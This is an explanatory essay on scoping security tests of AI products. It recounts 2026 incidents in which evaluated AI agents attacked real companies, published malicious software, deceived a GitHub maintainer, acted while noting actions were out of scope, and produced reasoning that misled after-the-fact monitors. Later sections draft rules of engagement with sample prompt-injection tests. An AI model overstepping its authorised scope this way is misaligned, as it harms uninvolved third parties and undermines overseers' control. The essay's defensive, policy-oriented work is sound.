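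OpenAI hadn't run its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also strengthening its isolation and training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

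### A named target doesn't set a limit

All these evaluators gave the agents a target, but naming a target doesn't limit which other systems an agent may test. Irregular's instructions for the scenario with the name clash included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Yet Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope or limited where the agent could search for the flag.

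In the four runs with the name clash, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the company was real. But it treated the company as in scope because the names matched and it could reach the company from the exercise network. When Anthropic later reran parts of the record with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued the attack much less often. Clearer wording might therefore have prevented some of the damage.

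Wording had less effect on Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. OpenAI's agents are further evidence that a model can identify an action as out of scope and still do it.

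Relying on the agent to notice that a system is real is also risky. Good exercises contain realistic details, so a realistic login page is weak evidence that a system is real. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them carry on. Even the model that stopped may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

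The same bias can mislead a monitor. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in its tests. A monitor that blocks any connection to an unlisted address doesn't have to judge whether the agent's account of its situation is true.

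Evaluators can reduce name clashes by giving fictional companies addresses that end in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing so that nobody can register them. This makes the exercise slightly less realistic, and an agent with internet access could still search for the company's name and find a real business. These addresses therefore work best alongside isolation.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it might underestimate what a model can do. An evaluator could copy the tools and web pages that the agent needs into the test environment, or allow connections only to a short list of addresses. Either approach would miss some attacks, but that is acceptable when the alternative is to give an agent with reduced safeguards unrestricted access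 to the public internet.

Neither GitHub nor the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive had agreed to any of this. The AI companies had let AISI switch off their models' filters, but they couldn't consent on behalf of GitHub or the maintainer. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. AISI had isolated the agents from its own internal systems, which no agent tried to break into, but the open-source project had no such protection.

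### What critics say about the disclosures

The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions. He finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets (Willison, 2026). AISI largely concedes the point. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

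Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University, thinks such incidents are preventable. In Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), he said OpenAI could have asked its agent to look for vulnerabilities in the test environment before putting the agent inside. Under its new rules, Anthropic asks its partners to do this. Such a check wouldn't necessarily find every flaw, but it would be much better to discover one this way than to learn about it from Hugging Face.

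Another critic, whom Lawfare quotes, suspected a control failure in OpenAI's testing lab and asked why any company would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. OpenAI's August report partly supports this criticism, because it shows that OpenAI missed warnings for weeks and left its monitoring off. But the agents also exploited unknown flaws, which are hard to guard against, and OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

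The Record found nothing new in Irregular's account and noted that Irregular didn't specify the total number of incidents. Irregular says it waited for its customers to publish first, out of respect for their disclosure processes. That explains the delay, but not why it left out the total. The total matters because organisations that haven't detected an intrusion depend on the evaluators to tell them.

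The outside review of OpenAI's case was also narrow. It dealt mostly with 7 to 13 July and didn't cover the earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's planned fixes. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any redactions important to their conclusions. Their report is strong evidence about how the agents behaved, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the reasons its staff missed the warnings. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to employees and records outside the period of the incidents.

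### Outside researchers who use agents

Suppose a researcher with no connection to Wren's provider asks an agent to look for flaws in Wren. The agent might find the task-board company's server and start testing that too, even though Wren's provider can't authorise tests on that server.

Many existing rules on automated testing limit traffic volume, such as Anthropic's ban on tools that generate substantial traffic. Such rules wouldn't have stopped the agent that tried to deceive a maintainer in AISI's test, because a few messages and fake accounts produce hardly any traffic.

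The ordinary conduct rules are more useful here. A rule against deceiving people or entering someone else's account applies whether the tester or her agent does the testing. But if her agent runs overnight, it may copy a whole database before she can stop it.

A researcher can follow, on a smaller scale, much of what Anthropic asks of its partners. She can allow her agent to connect only to the listed addresses, give it only test accounts, withhold her own email and payment details, and watch the first runs. This would be voluntary, because Anthropic doesn't apply its partner rules to customers who use models with the normal safeguards.

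Those safeguards make an ordinary commercial agent safer than the ones in these incidents. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, running a model with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its first three incidents. A researcher who runs an open-weight model on her own computer may have no such filters, so her network limits matter more.

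### Who answers for what the agent does?

Nobody can sue an AI agent or take away its bounty. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for an autonomous agent's actions.

The difficulty is intent, because the Act's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, to imagine that a foreign state had intentionally carried out the same intrusion. He thinks people would call it cyber-espionage and a likely crime. The comparison conveys how serious the intrusion was, but it assumes the intent that a prosecutor of OpenAI would have to prove.

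A researcher would find it much harder to deny intent if she saw her agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue. She might also face a civil claim for negligence, which doesn't require proof that she meant to cause harm. And a service's terms may make her responsible for anything done through her account, even if she didn't type the commands herself.

Under both definitions of good-faith research, the tester must design the work to avoid harm. Before July 2026, a researcher could plausibly say she hadn't expected an agent to attack a company that nobody had mentioned. Several organisations have since published such cases, so leaving an agent unsupervised on the open internet is now harder to defend.

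More than one party may share the blame. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic wrote that the agents had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave them access, and neither company checked. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The same rule would suit outside researchers. A researcher who starts an agent chooses its tools and can switch it off, so the provider whose product she is testing should be able to hold her responsible if the agent leaves the permitted scope. In return, the provider could keep its safe harbour in place when an agent leaves the scope despite sensible limits, provided that she stops it and reports what happened.

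### Does silence count as permission?

In its technical report, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, AISI acknowledges that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, and it considers this a possible cause of the incident. AISI still classed the 19 actions as unsanctioned, because it had intended to authorise attacks only on the simulated networks.

If a policy lists the systems that outside researchers may test, any system it doesn't mention is normally off limits. If it lists a system but doesn't mention agents, a researcher can reasonably treat an agent like any other testing tool, as long as it keeps to the rules on traffic, data and conduct. This is less safe if the policy bans automated tools in general terms, and the researcher should then ask the provider before starting. Researchers can never treat a policy's silence as permission to test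 another company's service, because the provider couldn't have given that permission explicitly either.

A researcher who gives her agent a copy of the policy shouldn't expect it to interpret what the policy leaves out as she would. Opus 4.7 treated a real company as in scope partly because it could reach the company's website. She should tell the agent that anything not on the list of permitted targets is forbidden, and also block access to everything else on the network.

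## How can a provider write the scope into its rules of engagement?

When a policy leaves something out, a researcher and her agent both have to guess. A provider can prevent most of this guessing by drafting its scope in nine steps. The steps come in this order because the provider has to know who owns a system before deciding what testing to permit on it, and a promise not to sue is of little use to testers until they know which tests it covers.

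### From a list of parts to a list of permissions

**Step 1: The provider lists the components and their owners.** A provider can authorise tests only of what it owns or controls, so it needs an owner's name beside every component. Engineers should build the list by running some ordinary requests, such as the one for Wren's picnic list, and recording every server that receives anything. They shouldn't copy it from a design document, which might show the link to the task board but leave out a company that converts email attachments into text.

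The published scope then has to be specific. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines scope in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* as a set of systems, such as an organisation's public websites or a range of product versions. The name "Wren" alone doesn't define a set, because readers can't tell whether it includes the task board.

**Step 2: The provider marks each part as permitted, excluded or "ask first".** "Ask first" suits cases where the provider might allow a test but wants to know more about it, such as an unusually large study. It doesn't suit the task-board company's server, because only that company can give permission. Every "ask first" entry also takes up staff time and delays testers, and a provider that puts half its product in this category leaves much of the scope undecided. Each exclusion of the provider's own systems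 should have a reason and a review date, or a temporary exclusion may become permanent because nobody remembers to lift it.

**Step 3: The provider states which flaws testers may look for and, separately, which ones earn a reward.** It can write "forbidden" or "permitted but unpaid" instead of "out of scope". It should also specify on the rewards page what proof of harm is enough. If moving invented data between two test accounts earns the full reward, testers have no financial reason to try the attack on a real person.

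**Step 4: The provider names the model versions and says how it announces changes.** CERT/CC's range of product versions works for software that customers install, but Wren's users get whichever version the provider is running that day. The provider should show a version label in the product and change it whenever the model, system prompt, filter or tools change. With a dated public log of these labels, a tester can check whether results from different days came from the same system.

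The scope will also change. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research covers only work reported while the programme is active, so a researcher who finishes a study the day before a programme closes could lose protection by reporting it the day after. The provider can prevent this by accepting reports for 90 days after the programme closes.

### Limits on how people test

**Step 5: Set rules for accounts, data, query volume and automation.** Providers can base the query limit on the research they want to allow. The hiring-bias comparison described earlier needs about 3,130 answers, which would take four days at 1,000 messages a day but over a month at 100. Agent tasks need a separate limit, because a single request may keep an agent working for hours. A limit of 50 tasks a day would let a tester run two prompt injections 25 times each.

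The rules should allow scripts within the same limits, because otherwise the bias researcher would have to type every question by hand. If a tester uses an AI agent, the rules should also require her to block its network access to everything she has no permission to test, because the incidents of 2026 showed that an agent may ignore or misread written limits.

**Step 6: Say when testers must stop and whom they must tell.** A rule like "stop if you see another person's data" is easier to apply in the middle of a test than "stop if you cause harm". Each duty also needs a time limit, which CERT/CC suggests stating as a minimum or maximum, such as "within 2 business days". The provider's duties should have time limits too, including how soon it will acknowledge a report.

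Closing the window may not stop an AI test, so the provider should explain how to clear Wren's memory and cancel scheduled tasks, and give an emergency contact for anything the tester can't stop.

### What the provider promises

The seventh step is to say which document prevails if the rules of engagement conflict with the provider's usage policy or terms of service. Longpre and colleagues explain that breaking a company's usage policy also breaks its terms of service, and that the company can respond by closing the account or going to court. A tester who stays within the scope could therefore still breach both documents. HackerOne, GitHub and disclose.io's *Safe Harbor* template all address this by waiving conflicting restrictions for permitted research.

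GitHub waives "certain restrictions" in its "relevant site policies", so testers have to work out which ones it means. Naming the documents would be clearer. The scope should override them only for permitted testing, or someone might cite it to avoid paying for a subscription. The provider should also take down old policies so that testers don't find conflicting rules.

**Step 8: Stating the legal and technical safe harbours.** GitHub's legal promise is a good model because it names the laws under which GitHub treats research within its rules as authorised: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and California's computer crime law. A lawyer can compare that list directly with any claim a tester is worried about. But GitHub keeps the sole right to decide whether a violation was accidental or in good faith, which HackerOne advises against.

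HackerOne also recommends that legal protection apply by default. If it begins only when a researcher accepts terms while submitting her report, she can't be sure she was protected during the test. Registering in advance can help her keep her account, but her legal protection shouldn't depend on it.

**Step 9: Provide a contact who answers borderline questions by a deadline.** GitHub says that if it later has to judge whether a tester acted in good faith, having asked beforehand counts significantly in the tester's favour. GitHub and HackerOne both invite questions, but neither sets a deadline for answering them. Without a deadline, a provider can refuse a test by never replying.

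If the provider misses its deadline for answering a tester's question, the test should stay forbidden, since the provider could otherwise authorise something dangerous by overlooking an email. This rule rewards a slow provider, so overdue questions should go automatically to a named senior person. The provider can also publish its answers, without names, so that other testers don't have to ask the same questions.

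### A list of what is allowed, or a general permission?

A provider can list what testers may do and forbid everything else, or permit testing in general and list the exceptions. The choice matters if, for example, the provider adds a calendar connector to Wren on a Friday but doesn't update the scope until Monday. Nobody may test the connector over the weekend if the scope lists what is permitted, but if it lists only exceptions, testers may send hostile text to a calendar company that never agreed to it.

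A list is therefore better for anything that reaches other people, while a general permission is better for the model's answers, because outsiders are most useful when they find a kind of bad answer the provider hadn't thought of. A forgotten exception also does less damage with answers, since most jailbreaks stay in the tester's own session.

| Part | Better style | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model, system prompt and output filter | General permission | Nobody can list every flaw in advance |
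| Memory | General permission, within the tester's own accounts | She can see and delete her own notes |
| Web browsing | List | Wren could otherwise reach any website |
| Email connector and MCP servers | List | Other companies have to consent |
| An AI agent working for the tester | List | A network filter can enforce a short list, but nobody can name every system the agent must avoid |

Some tests involve both a general permission and a list of what is permitted. If a tester sends a jailbreak through a live task board, the general permission covers the jailbreak, but the list doesn't include the board. The scope should state that the whole test is then forbidden.

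The main weakness of a list is that it goes out of date. Microsoft's bounty policy avoids this by covering new services automatically. A provider that prefers a list could get a similar result by not releasing a new connector until somebody has marked it "permitted", "excluded" or "ask first".

### A sample scope for Wren

This draft gives general permission to test Wren's own parts and uses a list for everything they connect to. The provider runs practice mailboxes and task boards so that testers don't need real ones.

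1. **Permitted.** You may test the Wren apps, including the model, system prompt, output filter, memory and web browsing, from accounts you opened for testing. You may connect them to the practice mailboxes and task boards we provide, which hold invented data.
2. **Ask first.** Ask us before you use a real mailbox or exceed the limits in clause 6.
3. **Forbidden.** Do not test systems that other companies run, or anything this page doesn't list.
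4. **Flaws.** Report anything that could harm people, expose data or make Wren act without its user's consent. Our rewards page lists what we pay for. Unpaid work is still permitted.
5. **Versions.** The Wren menu shows the current version. Our change log records each new model, system prompt, filter and tool on the day it goes live. Give the version in your report.
6. **Limits.** You may send 1,000 messages and start 50 agent tasks a day, by hand or by script. If an AI agent tests for you, block its access to everything that clause 1 doesn't list, and stay able to stop it. You answer for what it does.
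7. **Data.** Use invented data. Do not view, copy or keep anyone else's. Never try to produce sexual material involving children, which is illegal even in a test.
8. **Stopping.** Stop at once if you see a stranger's data, reach a forbidden system or start something you can't undo. Tell us within 24 hours.
9. **Conflicts.** For permitted testing, this page overrides our terms of service and usage policy.
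10. **Our promises.** We authorise testing that follows this page. We won't sue you, report you to the police or close your account for it, and an honest mistake doesn't cancel this promise. If we suspend a registered test account by mistake, we'll restore it within two working days. An independent reviewer settles disputes about good faith. You may publish 90 days after reporting, but never dangerous outputs. We can't make promises for other companies or for the authorities.
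11. **Questions.** Write to our scope desk. We answer within three working days, and our written answers bind us. Until then, don't run the test.

### Five cases that test the draft

**An injected message moves dummy data between the tester's own accounts.** The tester opens two accounts, each with a practice mailbox. She emails the second account from the first, hiding an instruction in the message to forward an invented invoice. When she asks Wren to summarise the second mailbox, Wren sends the invoice to the first. Clause 1 clearly permits this.

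The answer is less clear if she puts the instruction on a web page. Clause 1 permits tests of web browsing, but her page sits on a hosting company's server, and clause 3 forbids testing systems that other companies run. The scope needs an exception for pages that testers publish themselves.

**She runs the same test with Wren connected to her real task board, which is on an outside company's live server.** She could argue that she is testing Wren and only using the board as any customer would. The provider could reply that the board's server received her hostile text. Clause 3 allows both readings because "test" could mean attacking a system or sending something through it.

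The revised clause forbids sending anything to another company's service unless that company has agreed in writing. It also replaces the "ask first" rule for real mailboxes, since the provider can't consent on the email company's behalf. OpenAI's looser rule for MCP allows more realistic tests, but leaves the tester to interpret the other company's terms. The stricter rule seems better for a public scope, as long as the provider keeps asking operators for consent.

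**A jailbreak yields easily found information.** She gets Wren to explain how to pick a simple lock. Wren's rules forbid this, but any library book on locks explains it. In clause 4, the provider asks for reports of things that "could harm people". This probably couldn't, so she might conclude that the test wasn't permitted. But she couldn't have known beforehand what Wren would write, so permission shouldn't depend on the result. Under the revised clause, she may try any jailbreak, but she won't be paid for this one.

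The same attempt could instead have produced instructions for a dangerous weapon. The draft has no stop condition for that, so clause 8 needs one.

**The shoe shop's sales assistant also runs on Wren's model.** Under clause 1 the tester may test "the model", but under clause 3 she may not test another company's system. Clause 1 includes the words "the Wren apps", so a careful reader would probably conclude that the shop is off limits, but the scope should be clear without such careful reading.

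The revised version lets her test the shop's assistant only if the shop has invited her in writing. Otherwise she can try the same attack in the Wren app and report the result there. If the shop invites her, she should use a separate access key, because the promise to restore accounts doesn't cover the shop's normal key.

**A test exposes a stranger's data.** She asks Wren to list its stored notes about her, and a stranger's home address appears. She has now viewed another person's data, which clause 7 forbids. Clause 8 requires her to stop, and clause 10 excuses honest mistakes, so she is probably protected, but she has to read three clauses together to know that. Clause 7 also forbids keeping the data, although she needs some evidence for her report.

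Under the revised clause, she has broken the rules if she set out to get a stranger's notes, but not if the address appeared by accident. In that case, she can send the conversation's ID instead of a copy. She can still look for this kind of leak on purpose by storing an invented note in one of her accounts and trying to retrieve it from the other.

These are the clauses that change:

- **Clause 1, added at the end:** You may also test our model inside another company's product if that company has invited you in writing.
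- **Clause 2:** Ask us before you exceed the limits in clause 6.
- **Clause 3:** A test must not send anything to a service that another company runs, unless that company has agreed in writing. We list the companies that have. You may use web pages that you published for the test. Our own systems are off limits unless clause 1 lists them.
- **Clause 4:** You may look for any unwanted behaviour, including jailbreaks, bias and copying, whatever the result turns out to be. Our rewards page lists what we pay for. Moving invented data between your own accounts is enough proof of a leak.
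- **Clause 6, second sentence:** If an AI agent tests for you, block its access to everything that clauses 1 and 3 don't permit, and stay able to stop it.
- **Clause 7, first two sentences:** Use invented data, and never aim a test at anyone else's. If a stranger's data appears anyway, you haven't broken this rule. Don't copy it. Send us the conversation's ID, and delete the conversation once we confirm that we have it.
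- **Clause 8, added to the first sentence:** or if Wren begins to give instructions for a weapon that could kill many people.

Writers are bad at spotting ambiguities in their own scope because they know what they meant. A provider could give the draft and the five cases to ten people who didn't help write the scope, and rewrite any clause on which their answers differ. If one tester in five would misread a clause, the chance that at least one of ten readers does so is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. For a clause that one in twenty would misread, the chance falls to about 40%, so this check will still miss some rare misunderstandings.

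### How well supported are the nine steps?

Published guidance mostly agrees with the procedure. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, which discusses the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 on securing AI systems, advises companies to publish a disclosure policy that defines scope, safe harbour and response expectations. HackerOne sells services for running disclosure programmes, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but government guidance also recommends all three elements.

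HackerOne advises companies to adopt a short, standard safe harbour, because researchers otherwise have to interpret many different texts, and custom wording has sometimes contradicted itself or the law. Clause 10 of the sample scope conflicts with this advice because it is custom-written. A provider could replace the clause's legal promises with HackerOne's statement, but would still have to write the rest itself, including a promise to keep accounts open.

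Agreement among templates isn't evidence that they work. HackerOne and GitHub offer wording, not measurements of how many more people test or report because of it. Some of the steps respond to problems that researchers have documented, while others are matters of judgement:

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Components and owners | Evidence: agents in the 2026 incidents reached real outside systems when the boundary was missing or unclear |
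| 2. Three labels | Judgement |
| 3. Flaws apart from rewards | Evidence that current wording is ambiguous; judgement that separate lists would bring more reports |
| 4. Versions | Evidence: researchers have measured changes in models whose names stayed the same |
| 5. Limits | Statistics for the number of queries a study needs; judgement for the daily limit |
| 6. Stop conditions | Evidence that some harmful tests ran for days unnoticed; judgement for the 24 hours |
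| 7. Which document prevails | Legal reasoning, and agreement among three templates |
| 8. Safe harbours | Researchers' accounts of suspensions and abandoned plans, but no measurement of what a safe harbour changes |
| 9. Answers by a deadline | Judgement |

A provider could gather better evidence with little effort by recording which clause each question to the scope desk is about. It would soon know which parts of the scope people don't understand.

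### What changes for evaluators under contract

An evaluator working under contract can negotiate its terms, so the contract can settle matters that a public scope leaves to the provider. The most detailed standard for such work is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and the current version dates from December 2025, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, RAND, SecureBio and Transluce among the forum's founding members and reports that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

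*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions that AEF-1 sets for a credible evaluation. Evaluators need at least the freedom to send the model any query, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how its results are presented.

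**The provider has to supply access.** A public scope covers what testers may do with a product they can already use, but a contract has to specify what the provider will supply. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, co-developed AEF-1 and has published the practices it follows under the standard. It asks for a model version as close as possible to the public release and another without safety filters or safety training. Step 4 therefore becomes a list of exact versions, with start and end dates for the evaluator's access.

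**The evaluator chooses what to investigate.** "Scope" can mean the systems an evaluator may touch or the risks it studies, so the control over scope that AEF-1 gives evaluators need not conflict with a provider's right to set limits. The provider has to decide which systems the evaluator may touch, because it is responsible for them and for its customers' data. Within those limits, the evaluator should decide which risks to study and how. If the limits prevent a proper test, the evaluator should be free to tell readers so, as SecureBio does in its public reports.

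**Rewards for findings disappear.** A bug bounty pays only when a tester finds something. SecureBio accepts payment for the cost of some assessments but never lets funding depend on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for the same rule for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The difference makes sense because a bounty hunter reports individual flaws, which staff can check for themselves, while readers of an evaluation also rely on its overall judgement of how safe the system is. Paying evaluators for unfavourable results could distort that judgement as much as paying them for favourable ones.

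**The contract can set the rules for publication.** SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information. Developers may not remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio says whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. A provider could copy these rules into its contract almost word for word.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers with different rights, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (October 2026). Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrowly defined investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and roughly the same access as Anthropic's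 own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. In effect, Anthropic defines the lowest tier's scope by listing what is allowed, and METR's by listing exceptions to a general permission.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report. That may not count as a model assessment under its principles, but the need for approval is still hard to reconcile with the open letter's demand for full editorial control. A company that can refuse approval can suppress a whole report, whereas readers can at least question a redaction. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

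**Disclosure duties need to be in the contract too.** AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce has such a policy but warns that a binding agreement with a developer may prevent Transluce from following it. The two sides can avoid this by attaching the evaluator's policy to the contract and stating that the policy overrides the confidentiality clause, except for specific kinds of information.

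**Conflicts of interest need more attention than AEF-1 gives them.** Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the standard's checklist for asking only whether evaluation staff currently work for the provider or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures about an assessment of Anthropic, where the answer about simultaneous employment was "No" while one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, so an honest evaluator would probably mention the job talks anyway, but a specific question is better because it doesn't leave people to judge their own conflicts. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months. A provider could copy that period into its contract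 and add a ban on job negotiations until the evaluator has published.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back. Adan and colleagues found a related problem in twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint testing exercises. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access behind it were never more than partially independent. This follows partly from the study's definition, which counts an evaluator as independent only if it can keep working without risking its access, but the practical point is sound. A contract can prevent the provider from withdrawing access after a critical report by guaranteeing it for a fixed period, perhaps covering the next two model releases. The evaluator may still worry about what happens after that.

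None of this gives the provider authority over other companies' systems. After the 2026 incidents, a contract should list the permitted network addresses, forbid everything else, and name the person who checks the isolation before each run.
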